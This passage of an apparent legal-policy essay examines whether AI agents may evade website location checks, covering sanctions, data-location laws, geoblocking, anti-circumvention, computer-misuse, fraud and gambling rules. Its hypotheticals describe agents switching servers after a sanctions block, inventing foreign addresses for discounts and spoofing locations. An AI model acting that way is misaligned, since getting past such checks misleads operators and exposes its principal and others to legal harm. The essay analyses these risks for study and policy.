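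Neither settlement involved an AI system, so applying them to one requires inference. The easiest case is a company that replaces its support desk with a chatbot. Most of the Exodus team were independent contractors, many of them outside the United States, but OFAC still held the company responsible for what they wrote. It is hard to see why the company would be less responsible for software it chose and configured. If the chatbot told a user in Iran that an exchange was blocking Iranians because of sanctions and then suggested a VPN, the facts would be almost the same as in May 2018.

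A general-purpose agent goes further than the Exodus staff did, because it can switch the connection and place the trade itself. An American developer that provides such an agent to someone in Iran may be supplying a prohibited service as well as causing the exchange to supply one. A user in Chicago who instructs the agent on behalf of a cousin in Tehran may also be liable, for facilitation or evasion. A developer that did not know about the task could still face strict civil liability for its own prohibited service. It is less clear whether the developer would have "caused" the exchange's violation, particularly if the user lied to the agent about the cousin's location.

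It is harder to say what would count as the company's knowledge. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017) focus on what supervisors and managers knew. An agent may complete thousands of tasks that no manager ever sees, and if the model identifies a block as due to sanctions, the law has not settled whether that counts as the company's knowledge. But the guidelines also cover what the company should have known from readily available information. An agent's log might record that an exchange was refusing Iranian users because of sanctions, and that the agent then changed servers. A company that stored such logs and never looked at them would be in a position rather like that of ShapeShift, which had IP addresses but did not screen them.

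A company might therefore prefer an agent that never asks the reason for a block, because knowing it can multiply the base penalty by 378. Something like this is covered by the guidelines, which include whether a business process was designed to shield the company from actual knowledge. Unknowing violations can also add up to a large base penalty, as ShapeShift's $39.5 million shows. A company whose agent can make many more mistakes than a support desk has more to gain from checking.

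Many of the 242 lesser violations were ordinary technical support that was illegal only because it went to someone in Iran. Exodus had no effective location check to warn its staff. An agent that applied the legal-requirement test only to the location checks it found, and obeyed every legally required one, could have committed these violations too.

### Laws on where data may go

Data location laws restrict where organisations may keep certain data or who in other countries may access it. Unlike location checks, they may apply even if a website never asks users where they are. The Russian, Chinese and American laws differ widely.

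Russia has the most literal data location law, Federal Law No. 242-FZ, which since September 2015 has required organisations that collect Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 expressly forbids using foreign databases for this initial collection. A firm can still send a copy abroad afterwards if it follows separate transfer rules, which include notifying the regulator. Russia blocked LinkedIn under the storage rule in November 2016.

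A recruiter in Moscow might ask an agent to collect job applications. If the agent builds an online form and saves the answers in a spreadsheet on an American cloud service, the recruiter has probably broken the storage rule, even though the agent gave its true location throughout and the cloud service had no reason to refuse.

China's rules focus more on data exports. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives most firms three routes for sending personal data abroad: a government security assessment, a standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification. Rules from March 2024 base the route on how many people's data the firm has exported since 1 January of the current year. In general, a firm needs the security assessment once it has exported data on more than a million people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. A firm that has exported non-sensitive data on fewer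 than 100,000 people is usually exempt from all three, as are transfers needed for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking.

An agent booking one traveller's room in Paris would therefore run little legal risk. An agent that sent a Shanghai hotel chain's whole guest list to a model hosted in Singapore to remove duplicates might need government approval first. Chinese regulators also count it as an export when someone abroad can view or download data stored on a server in China, so the agent could export the list by giving someone abroad the password.

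The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, most of which took effect in April 2025, restricts who can have access to the data. It covers transactions by US persons that could give such data to "countries of concern" or to people and companies linked to them. As issued, the rule names six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It bans some transactions outright, including the sale of bulk data, and allows others, such as hiring a supplier or an employee, only if the American firm meets federal security requirements.

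"Bulk" can mean quite small numbers. The threshold is 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 devices for precise location data, and 10,000 people for health or financial records, counted over the preceding 12 months. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or the names are removed.

The American rule does not generally require data to stay in the United States, and keeping it there is not enough to comply. Suppose a chain of clinics in Boston asks an agent to find a cheap contractor to transcribe 12,000 patient records. The agent hires a firm in Singapore. A company in Shanghai owns 60% of it, which makes the firm a "covered person" under the rule. If the firm's staff can read the records, the clinics may be in breach even if the files stay on a server in Virginia.

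The data rule also rests on IEEPA, so it carries the same maximum penalties as the Iran sanctions, and it has its own prohibitions on evasion and on causing a violation. Its main prohibitions apply to a US person who acts "knowingly", which includes a person who reasonably should have known. Reasonable ignorance can therefore mean that there was no violation, whereas under the Iran rules ignorance mostly affects the size of the penalty.

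### When there is no check to respect

Under the legal-requirement test, an agent classifies the location checks it encounters. In the Moscow, Shanghai and Boston examples, it encounters none. The upload succeeds, the contractor accepts the work, and no "not available in your region" message appears. An agent could therefore apply the test correctly and still break the law for its principal.

The rule of law-following AI does better here in principle, because it applies to any illegal action, even when no check prompts the agent to consider the law. In practice, an agent may not have the facts to tell whether an action is illegal. It would have to know whose data it holds, who owns the contractor, and how much the principal has already sent. If an agent sends 400 new patients' records a day to the Singapore firm, it crosses the 10,000 threshold on the 26th day, even though that day's task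 looks the same as the previous day's.

The company that deploys the agent is usually better placed to handle this. It can decide in advance where the agent may store files and which suppliers may see them, and have the agent stop and ask before it sends data anywhere new. Amazon's proxy feature already gives hospitals and banks such control. These limits would bind the agent because its principal set them, even if the agent can't identify the law behind them.

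Location spoofing can also create a data location problem when the check is purely commercial. Suppose an agent is working through a Russian firm's new customer forms and opens a shopping site that hides some prices from Russian visitors. The legal-requirement test would let the agent appear to be in the United States. An ordinary proxy that only relays encrypted traffic would probably leave the customer data where it was. But if the agent moves its whole session to a hosted browser in Virginia and keeps filling in the forms there, the browser may save Russian customers' details on an American server.

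## What location checks do firms choose, and is it lawful to evade them?

Firms choose location checks mainly because they hold the rights to a film or match in only some countries, or because their prices vary by country. A visitor who evades such a check usually breaks the site's terms and risks losing their account. Some evasions can also break copyright, computer-misuse or fraud law. In the European Union, however, some commercial location blocks are unlawful.

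Commercial geoblocks are common. In a European Commission inquiry into online trade, 38% of the retailers and 68% of the digital content providers that responded used geoblocking, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2018).

### Selling a film country by country

The owner of a film can sell the rights to show it in each country separately. Suppose a Danish producer needs €5 million to make a thriller. Before filming starts, a French broadcaster agrees to pay €1.5 million for France and a German streaming service agrees to pay €2 million for Germany. The producer borrows against those contracts and raises the rest from smaller sales and public grants.

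Both buyers want exclusivity, so the producer promises each that nobody else will offer the film in its country. To keep that promise to the French broadcaster, the producer makes the German service agree to block viewers outside Germany. If French viewers could easily watch the film on the German service, the French broadcaster would pay less for the next one.

Sports leagues sell live matches in much the same way, usually for a few seasons at a time. A match loses most of its value once it ends, so a broadcaster has little chance to win back viewers who watch it elsewhere.

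A streaming service therefore chooses to sign a copyright licence. Trimble (2017) notes in *To Geoblock, or Not To Geoblock* that the service must then geoblock if the licence requires it. The block is still commercial, because the duty comes from a private contract. But an agent that evades the block affects the producer and the French broadcaster as well as the site.

People disagree about whether this system is worth keeping. Connect Europe's *Evaluation of Geo-blocking Regulation*, a telecoms industry submission made with the trade body GSMA, argues that producers need territorial exclusivity to raise money and manage risk. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture, wants the Commission to improve access to films and television across the EU, and says talks with the industry achieved nothing meaningful. Exclusive sales help to pay for films, but they can leave a film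 unavailable in a country where nobody bought the rights. If a viewer there evades the block, no local broadcaster loses a customer, although the rights might later sell for less.

### Two prices for one subscription

Firms can have reason to set regional prices even when no licence requires them to. Suppose a music app costs €12 a month in Ireland and €4 in a poorer country, with 1,000 subscribers in each. Serving an extra subscriber costs the firm almost nothing, and nobody in the poorer country would pay €12. The table shows the firm's monthly revenue as Irish subscribers spoof their location to pay the lower price.

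| Irish subscribers who cross over | Subscribers paying €12 | Subscribers paying €4 | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | €16,000 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,100 | €15,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 | €12,000 |

When 100 people cross over, they save €8 each, and the firm loses €800 in total. At 500, the firm earns the same as it would by charging €12 everywhere and losing all its customers in the poorer country. If any more cross over, the firm earns more by dropping the lower price. The 1,000 people in the poorer country then lose the service, although none of them evaded the location check.

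The loss is smaller if some of those who cross over would never have paid €12, because each of them brings the firm an extra €4. But AI agents could make crossing over much more common. Many people would not bother to spoof their location to save €8, but an agent told to find the lowest price could do it for every user.

Regional pricing does not always favour poorer customers. Australians paid higher prices for technology, partly because of geoblocking, and Yu (2019) cites an Australian parliamentary report on this "Australia tax" and its effect on people with low incomes. Yu also cites a study of Morocco that recommended free import of works their owners sold more cheaply abroad.

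### Trimble's other reasons

Trimble's *The Future of Cybertravel* (2012) lists several reasons besides licensing and pricing for location checks that no law requires. Operators use them to tailor pages and advertisements to local visitors, to avoid countries where they might face lawsuits, taxes or regulation, and for security. A bank, for example, may refuse a foreign login because it looks like fraud.

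Trimble sees little reason to stop people viewing content that an operator has localised only for convenience, noting that Google and Lufthansa let users switch between country versions. She finds it difficult to defend evading checks that exist for contractual, jurisdictional or security reasons. If the bank chose to block foreign logins without any law requiring it, the legal-requirement test would allow an agent to evade the block, even though it protects the account holder. Trimble asks whether the law could allow for customers who want to reach their own accounts from abroad. An agent can usually help such customers more safely by asking them to verify their identity with the bank.

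### Breach of terms

A site's terms often forbid evasion. Under its terms in 2016, Netflix let subscribers watch a title only where it had licensed that title, and said it would verify their location, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Netflix Blocks the Unblockers* (2016). Netflix responded to proxies by blocking them and limiting users to their local catalogue. The BBC has also said that using iPlayer from outside the UK breaks its terms, according to TechRadar's *BBC blocking VPN users from iPlayer*. But it said it tries to keep the service open to schools and companies in the UK that use private VPNs.

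Operators normally respond by refusing the service or closing the account. They could sue for damages, but in the music app example the firm loses at most €8 a month on a single subscriber, far less than a lawsuit would cost. If an operator closes a game account over one discounted purchase, though, the user could lose a collection bought over ten years.

Terms bind only visitors who have agreed to them, and courts are less willing to enforce terms behind an inconspicuous link. Agents may make agreement easier to prove. Nearly all US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. An agent that clicks "I agree" may therefore bind its principal to a ban on location spoofing that the principal has never seen.

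### US anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (quoted in Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*). Circumventing a measure includes avoiding or bypassing it. A measure qualifies if it ordinarily requires information or a process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before giving access.

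A streaming service's location check seems to fit. The film's owner insists that the service check each visitor's address and send the film only if the address passes. A viewer who spoofs a location avoids that check.

The opposing argument is that a viewer who gives a location check an answer it accepts has not circumvented it. Courts have disagreed on a similar question about passwords. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal judge in New York held that logging in with someone else's valid password was not circumvention. A federal judge in California took the opposite view of unauthorised passwords in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010).

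US appeals courts also disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful without a link to copyright infringement. *This Content is Unavailable in Your Geographic Region* (Berry, 2023) examines what this means for streaming through VPNs. The Federal Circuit required a link in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute about garage-door remotes. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required none in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a bot that played an online game. It is doubtful that someone who only watches a stream at home infringes copyright under US law, so a viewer who uses a VPN might be liable in California but not in a court that followed *Chamberlain*.

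Nowicki's *Equating Cybertravel with Physical Travel* (2017) proposes that courts treat a viewer who only appears to be in Chicago as if they were there, since a Dubliner who flies to Chicago may lawfully watch what Chicagoans watch. This would protect such viewers from civil liability under section 1201. Nowicki also argues that cybertravel reduces piracy and offers business, educational and cultural benefits.

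The comparison has a weakness, because flights are expensive and spoofing is nearly free. Trimble notes that copyright owners already accept some "spillover" from real travellers, who buy a work in one country and take it home. They can tolerate this because few people travel just to see a film. An agent that makes every user a virtual traveller would remove that limit. Contrary to Nowicki, Berry proposes that Congress follow Austria and make people liable for circumventing a technological measure to stream a copyright work.

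Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools primarily designed for circumvention. Ordinary VPNs and general-purpose agents have many other uses, so this ban probably does not cover them. A developer that sold an agent for watching other countries' catalogues would be taking a much bigger risk.

### EU anti-circumvention law

Article 6 of EU copyright Directive 2001/29 requires member states to protect "effective" technological measures against circumvention. It covers people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing one. A viewer whose connection happens to pass through another country would normally not know this, but someone who reads "not available in your region" and tells their agent to switch countries would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

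The directive does not mention location checks, but it defines technological measures broadly enough that a check that protects a film could qualify. In the Anne Frank judgment of 2026, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a publisher's geoblock can be effective even if a VPN defeats it. Trimble (2026) points out in *CJEU Judgment on Geoblocking & Standards for Knowledge of Foreign Copyright Laws* that the judgment does not address the VPN user's own liability. Berry notes that EU countries have split over whether circumvention must be connected with infringement.

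Courts have given little guidance on whether evading a commercial location block is lawful. A commentary from the law firm Finnegan attributes this to the small number of lawsuits, most of which settle. An individual viewer is therefore unlikely to face a claim, but that doesn't give the viewer a right to evade the block.

Some laws allow people to evade certain location checks. Australia's copyright law does not protect certain measures that stop people in Australia from playing a lawful copy of a film or game they bought abroad. The exception suits region-coded discs rather than streaming, since a person who streams a film has not bought a copy.

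### Computer-misuse law

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people from accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Operators can sue under it, but they must usually have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

*Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013) is the case closest to location spoofing. 3Taps copied classified ads from Craigslist's public website. Craigslist told the company by letter to stay away and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps kept copying the ads through other addresses and proxies. A federal judge in California allowed Craigslist's claim to proceed because 3Taps knew Craigslist had banned it and deliberately evaded the block.

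A regional message is addressed to everyone in a region, not to a particular user. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit remarked that bypassing an IP block does not by itself make access unauthorised, since the user may not know about the block or may think it was meant for someone else. Power Ventures lost because Facebook had also sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

The Supreme Court then narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter them. It worried that a broader reading would criminalise people for breaking ordinary website rules, such as by embellishing a dating profile. Goldman's *Article on Bypassing Geographic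 Content Restrictions Using Borrowed IP Addresses* had listed false registration details among the legal issues that cybertravel raised, citing the prosecution of Lori Drew over a fake MySpace profile. *Van Buren* makes such cases much harder to bring.

The court left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits or whether contracts can too. A location check is a technical barrier, so evading one is riskier than ignoring a contract term. But the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that copying pages open to the public probably is not access without authorisation. An agent that looks up American prices on an open website from Dublin therefore faces little risk under this law. The risk is higher if it enters a members' area that the operator has closed to its principal, and higher still if the operator has told the principal or the developer to stop.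 Amazon has used the same law against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent.

### Fraud and false addresses

To get a lower price, a buyer may have to say they live in a country as well as appear to be there. If the Irish subscriber enters an invented address in the poorer country, they are making a false statement to save money.

US wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over electronic communications. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who obtains money or property through an important lie can commit wire fraud without intending to cause a financial loss. That weakens the argument that the firm lost nothing because the buyer would never have paid €12. It is less certain that a month's access to a music app counts as property.

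English law is clearer about lies to machines. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can be the basis for a fraud charge even if it goes to an automated system that no human monitors. The prosecution must still prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause loss, but a buyer who pays €4 instead of €12 keeps €8 that would otherwise go to the seller.

Police are very unlikely to pursue one person over €8 a month. They would be much more likely to pursue someone who used agents to buy 5,000 cheap subscriptions and resell them in Ireland. If an agent invents the address without being asked, its principal may not have intended any fraud, but that defence weakens if the principal notices the address and keeps using the account. A false address can also cause the seller to charge the wrong sales tax, which concerns the tax authority as well as the seller.

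### Blocks that EU law forbids

The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2018/302*, has applied since December 2018. It prohibits traders from blocking customers' access to a website because of their nationality or residence, or redirecting them to another country's version without their consent. It also applies to traders from outside the EU that sell there.

The European Commission's *10 Key Features of the Geo-blocking Regulation* (2018) gives the example of an Irish customer who tries to open an Italian clothing shop's website and is redirected to its Irish version. The shop may charge different prices on the two versions, but it must let her use the Italian one. It must also sell to her on the same terms as an Italian customer if she collects the clothes in Italy or has them sent somewhere the shop delivers. It does not have to ship to Ireland. An AI agent shopping for her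 can therefore request the Italian version without spoofing its location.

Customers have similar rights when they buy web hosting, cloud services, or something they will use in person, such as a hotel room or a concert ticket. The regulation does not cover customers who buy to resell.

The regulation also leaves out many of the services that people most want to unblock. It does not apply at all to film, television or sports streaming, financial services, transport or gambling. Traders selling e-books, music, games or software must not block customers in other EU countries from their websites, but they may still refuse to sell to them. The regulation would therefore not help the woman in Dublin whose American app refused to sell her a season pass for live matches.

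A trader may block customers when this is necessary to comply with EU law or a member state's law, but it must give a clear and specific reason in the language of the site the customer tried to open. This rule resembles the legal-requirement test, but it applies to traders, who must drop certain blocks unless a law requires them. If a trader disobeys, customers can complain to national bodies, but the rule does not permit them to spoof their location.

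The European Court of Auditors found such disputes difficult to resolve and many consumers unaware of the help available, Euronews (2025) reported. The auditors acknowledged progress but found that countries still did not apply the rules uniformly. In October 2025, the Commission opened a consultation that included access to copyright content across borders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation as part of evaluation of Geo-Blocking Regulation*. MLex's *EU geo-blocking rules open for feedback ahead of 2026 overhaul* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to adopt an evaluation report in the second quarter of 2026. The United Kingdom has revoked the EU regulation, so a customer in Belfast cannot rely on UK law for the same rights.

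Competition law can also make a commercial geoblock unlawful. In 2021 the Commission fined Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, and five publishers €7.8 million in total for blocking the use of some games outside particular European countries. The EU's General Court rejected Valve's challenge in 2023.

In an earlier case, Karen Murphy, who ran a pub in Portsmouth, showed English football using a cheaper Greek satellite card. The Court of Justice held in 2011 that broadcasters' licences could not ban the sale of such cards to viewers in other EU countries. It also held that a foreign card was not an "illicit device" under EU law merely because the buyer had given a false name and address. Murphy could still need the copyright owner's permission to show parts of the broadcast in a pub. The ruling was about satellite cards, so it does not establish a right to spoof a location online.

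### Taking a subscription abroad

EU law does much more for subscribers who travel. The portability regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/1128* (2017), requires paid streaming services to give subscribers the same content at no extra charge while they are temporarily in another EU country. An Irish subscriber on holiday in Lisbon should see her Irish catalogue, and any contrary term in her contract is unenforceable.

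The regulation solves the licensing problem by treating her viewing as taking place only in Ireland. Nowicki wanted courts to use a similar fiction based on where a viewer pretends to be, whereas the EU based its fiction on where the subscriber actually lives. In 2012, Trimble had raised residence as an alternative to physical location when she imagined a "digital passport" that would tell websites where a user was or lived. Michael Madison, reviewing her article for Jotwell, noted that she acknowledged serious privacy risks in the idea.

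Under EU rules, a provider checks a customer's residence at sign-up or renewal by no more than two methods, such as a bank card and a billing address, without needing a passport. An IP address is not enough at that stage, but the provider may use one alone if it later has reasonable doubts about where the customer lives. It must destroy the data as soon as the check is complete.

If the service wrongly refuses the subscriber in Lisbon, her agent could make her appear to be in Ireland. This would misstate her location, but it would get her only what the law already entitles her to. The harm seems small, although proving her residence to the provider would be safer and more honest. The regulation covers only travel within the EU, so she would have no such right in Chicago. It also does not cover someone who has moved to Lisbon permanently but kept an Irish account.

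### Which evasions carry real legal risk

Evading a geoblock can carry legal risk even when the operator runs it for commercial reasons. The risk depends mostly on what the visitor does to get past the check. Looking at another country's public prices carries little risk. Watching another country's film catalogue at home probably breaks the service's terms and may break anti-circumvention law, but the likely consequence is a blocked stream or a lost account.

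The serious legal risks begin when someone gives a false address to get a discount, keeps evading a check after a personal warning, or sells others a way to evade it. The legal-requirement test would allow all three at a purely commercial site.

An AI developer could also face greater liability than a single viewer because its agent may act for many users. US law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court decided that a film service's location check was a protected measure, and held a developer responsible for an agent that evaded it once for each of 2,000 users, damages could range from $400,000 to $5 million. Wilful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, which is a greater concern for a company that charges for its agent than for someone watching a film at home.

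## Whose location counts when the agent runs somewhere else?

Most location checks are about the person an agent acts for, so it rarely matters where the agent runs. But the connection a website receives is usually the agent's, which can point to the wrong country even when no one intends to deceive. For example, a user in Ireland might subscribe to an agent whose deployer (the company that offers it to users) is in Singapore and runs it on a server in Virginia.

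### Where hosted agents appear to be

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that each have their own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT can also use a browser on a remote computer, which keeps working after the user closes their own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* does not say which country that computer is in or where it will appear to be.

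Business customers can have OpenAI store their data and run its models in a chosen region, but OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says these settings do not require all of a Dot's cloud-computer activity to stay in that region. So a German firm that chooses Europe cannot assume that websites will see its Dots as located in Europe.

In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, based in France, sent six agents to websites they had built and recorded where the connections appeared to come from (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Agents running on the researchers' own machines used the local internet address. OpenAI's cloud-hosted ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's network in the European Union, but a test from France cannot show whether it would do the same for a user in New Jersey.

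The hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern connected to websites through residential proxies in the United States. A service that checks IP addresses labelled only 1 to 2% of their visits as coming from data centres. A website would therefore have taken a researcher in Lille for someone at home in the United States, even though the agents were running on their default settings.

Other signals, such as time zone, can be wrong too. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that Manus, Meta's cloud agent, reported its time zone as UTC, and that Skyvern reported New York time on a Mac where other agents reported Los Angeles time. A site that compares time zones with internet addresses might suspect deception when the agent just has unusual defaults.

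Sites can recognise some agents. ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests so that sites can verify that they came from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The signature doesn't give the user's location, but a site that recognises it can tell that the internet address belongs to the agent's computer and can ask for the user's location separately.

### When a proxy makes the location truer

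A person's apparent location can be wrong even when they aren't using an agent. According to a reply in *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, Cursor may block some models for a user in Japan if their traffic passes through China. A Japanese proxy would make that user's apparent location more accurate. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns that people who return from an unsupported country may still get errors at home.

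Apple's Private Relay shows that a service can hide a user's internet address from websites and still give them the user's region. It sends Safari traffic through two relays run by different companies, so that neither company can see both who the user is and what they are browsing. Apple's *iCloud Private Relay Overview* (2021) describes two settings. One gives the site an address that matches the user's approximate city-level area, and the other preserves only the country and time zone.

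Cloudflare's *iCloud Private Relay* describes how Apple's relay estimates the user's location from their internet address, converts it into a coarse map code, and passes on the code without the address. The system has protections to stop users from faking the code. Cloudflare tests the result by searching for "pizza near me" and checking that the restaurants are nearby.

Private Relay can give a user the wrong location. One user on the American west coast complained in an Apple forum that it had placed them in St Barts, in the Caribbean, for about a month. The broader setting, which preserves only the country and time zone, is also too vague for some checks. It could place a New Jersey user in Virginia, because the two states share a time zone.

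A company that hosts agents could use a similar method, estimating the user's area from their connection to the agent and choosing an outgoing address there. Cloudflare documents a proxy, offered to other firms, that can show a site the user's city rather than the location of a distant data centre. Since the technology allows this, hosts that send everyone's traffic through American homes have chosen to do so.

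### Which country's law, and which fact?

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. They also suggest that a system could use real-time location data to work out which law applies. For a hosted agent, that data would have to come from the user's device, because the agent's own address might only reveal the location of a data centre or proxy.

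More than one of these options can apply at once. A deployer in Nebraska has to obey American sanctions even if its server is in Ireland and its user is in Japan, and the user is still subject to Japanese law. Deciding whose law applies also does not settle what a particular location check is about, because the rules in the table depend on different facts.

| Rule | Fact that matters | Does the location of the agent's server matter? |
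|---|---|---|
| New Jersey online casinos | Where the player physically is | No |
| Regulation S | Where the buyer is when ordering, and where they live | No |
| US sanctions on Iran | Whether the customer is in Iran or ordinarily lives there | Not for deciding who the customer is |
| EU streaming portability | The subscriber's home country | No |
| Russia's data storage law | Where the database is | Yes, if the agent stores the data there |

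The same user can therefore have several correct answers to "where are you?", and an agent needs to know which one the check requires.

### Where a bet is made

US gambling law deals directly with data that passes through another state. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, the payments law that New Jersey casinos cite in their warnings, requires an internet bet to be legal both where someone initiates it and where someone receives it. It also provides that "intermediate routing of electronic data shall not determine the location" of a bet (*31 U.S.C. § 5362*, as reproduced by OpenJurist).

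The Act also exempts bets made entirely within one state if that state authorises them and requires checks reasonably designed to block people outside the state. New Jersey's sports betting law repeats the routing rule. Virginia's does too, according to PocketLaw's *Intermediate routing of electronic data*.

Suppose a woman in Newark asks an agent to bet $20 on a basketball team through a New Jersey betting site. The agent's browser runs on a server in Virginia. If the server only relays her instruction, it does not make her wager a Virginia bet under the routing rule. But the agent also opens the site, fills in the amount and presses the button, so someone could argue that the bet begins in Virginia.

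In the closest precedent, *State of California v. Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel* (2018), a Native American tribe ran online bingo from servers on its land in California and employed a person there to act as each player's "Legally Designated Agent". The tribe argued that the gambling took place on its land. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the players initiated their bets elsewhere in California, where the bets were illegal. The tribe's software had correctly verified that the players were in California, but this did not make the bets legal.

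By the same reasoning, the Newark woman probably initiates her bet in New Jersey if she chooses the team and the amount. The case is stronger if she also confirms the bet herself. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment, and in the bingo case a player's click on "Submit Request!" was the last human action. Where the bet begins is less clear if she tells the agent to bet whenever it finds good odds and it picks a game while she is asleep. The court did not have to consider a case like this, because the tribe's proxy made no choices and the tribe did not contest that the players' clicks were bets.

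Florida and Wisconsin have rules that make the location of the betting operator's server decisive. Florida's agreement with the Seminole Tribe treats a bet as taking place at the tribe's servers, according to National Law Review's *Federal Appellate Court Rules Florida Seminole Compact Legal Under Federal Law*. The agreement still requires the player to be in Florida. Wisconsin has adopted a similar approach, as InfoLawGroup's *Wisconsin Legalizes Online Sports Wagering* explains. Neither rule helps a user whose own agent runs in one of those states.

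The routing rule also has limits, because the Act says it does not alter other gambling laws. A lawyer writing in Public Gaming in 2018 saw a significant risk that courts would apply the Wire Act to sports bets routed across state lines. That risk falls mainly on betting businesses rather than on the woman in Newark.

### A user in New Jersey with an agent in Virginia

New Jersey's ban on automated play might rule out the Newark bet anyway, but the same location problem would arise on a site that allowed agents. The agent could rely on its server's location, pass on the user's, or choose a different one.

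If the site relies on the server's location, it places the woman in Virginia and refuses her bet. This prevents her from placing a lawful bet but breaks no gambling law. The reverse case is worse because if a man in Virginia uses an agent that runs in New Jersey, a site that checks only the internet address will accept a bet it should refuse. Nobody has changed a setting to cause this error, but an agent that has the man's location can detect it.

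Passing on the user's location gives the right result in both cases. The best way to do this is to let the betting site check the woman's phone directly, because the site then does not have to trust the agent. A proxy in New Jersey would also show the correct state, but the site cannot distinguish her proxy from one used by a gambler in Nevada, so it has good reason to refuse both.

The location the agent reports for her must also be current. If she starts the task in Newark and then takes a train to Philadelphia, an agent that keeps reporting Newark gives a false location. An agent that works for hours while its user is away is particularly likely to make this mistake.

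The agent might instead appear to be in a third location, such as Pennsylvania, because a betting site there offers better odds. Neither the woman nor the server is in Pennsylvania, so the only reason to appear there is to pass a check that should stop her.

### What makes a location false?

Location spoofing requires a deliberately false location, but the reported location could be compared with the server's or the user's. If the server's location were the standard, an agent running in Virginia would be spoofing when it truthfully reported that its user was in Newark. Always using the user's physical location would work for casinos but not for rules about residence.

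The location should instead match the fact that the check is meant to establish. An agent therefore spoofs when it deliberately gives a false answer about that fact to pass the check. Leaving a default unchanged also counts if the agent knowingly relies on its false answer, as in the case of the man in Virginia. An unnoticed error does not count, and neither does choosing France from a menu that is only for selecting a version of a shop.

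Suppose the woman from Dublin spends a week in Newark while her agent runs in Virginia.

- A New Jersey casino needs to know where she physically is. "New Jersey" is the true answer, even though she lives in Ireland.
- A foreign company selling shares under Regulation S needs to know where she is when she orders, as well as where she lives. If the agent gives only her Dublin address so that the seller will assume she is there, it is spoofing with a true address.
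- An Irish streaming service may have the rights to show a film only to people who are in Ireland. If the agent makes her appear to be in Dublin, it is spoofing, although she lives there and pays for the service.

If she then flies to Lisbon, EU portability rules make her home country the location that counts for that subscription, so using an Irish internet address would not be spoofing under this definition.

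The Lisbon case also exposes a weakness in the definition, because an agent could interpret a check as testing whichever fact suits its user. For example, if Polymarket's Ontario block stops a Montreal resident visiting Toronto, their agent might decide that only residence matters and show a Montreal address. But Polymarket may have meant to block visitors too, since that is simpler and safer for the company.

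An agent should therefore go by the fact the site measures unless the law or the site's published terms make a different fact decisive. Even then, it should use evidence the site can assess, such as the woman's Irish bank card, instead of disguising where she is.

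## Can an agent tell why it has been blocked?

An agent can rarely tell from a refusal why it was blocked. When researchers tested popular sites from Cuba in 2023, 88% of those that blocked Cuban visitors gave no informative notice of the reason. The legal-requirement test therefore depends on information that most site operators do not give the people they block.

### What a blocked visitor sees

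Web servers reply to requests with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page that does not exist. A site that refuses a visitor usually sends 403, "Forbidden", which means that the server understood the request but will not authorise it, without indicating why.

Many sites block visitors through a content delivery network, a company that serves their pages from computers around the world. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) tested 85,421 sites on one such network, Cloudflare, from Pakistan, Scotland, South Africa, Ukraine and the United States, and found 524 that used its country block. Blocked visitors saw a Cloudflare notice that the site's owner had "banned the country or region your IP address is in". An agent can learn from this notice who decided to block it, but not why. A betting site obeying its licence would show the same notice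 as a shop that does not ship abroad.

*Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,093 sites from a home connection in Cuba and compared the results with connections from the US and the UK. It also traced failed connections to separate the sites' own blocks from Cuban censorship. Of the 546 sites found to block Cuba, 151 never sent a page, so a visitor saw only a failed connection. Another 32 sent a refusal with status 200, the code for a successful request.

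The 88% figure understates the problem for an agent, because the researchers counted a notice as informative even if it only read "Not available in your area". An agent can learn from that wording that it has met a location check, but not whether the check is legally required or commercial. Two notices from Amazon's delivery network differed only in that one mentioned a country block and the other read "Request blocked".

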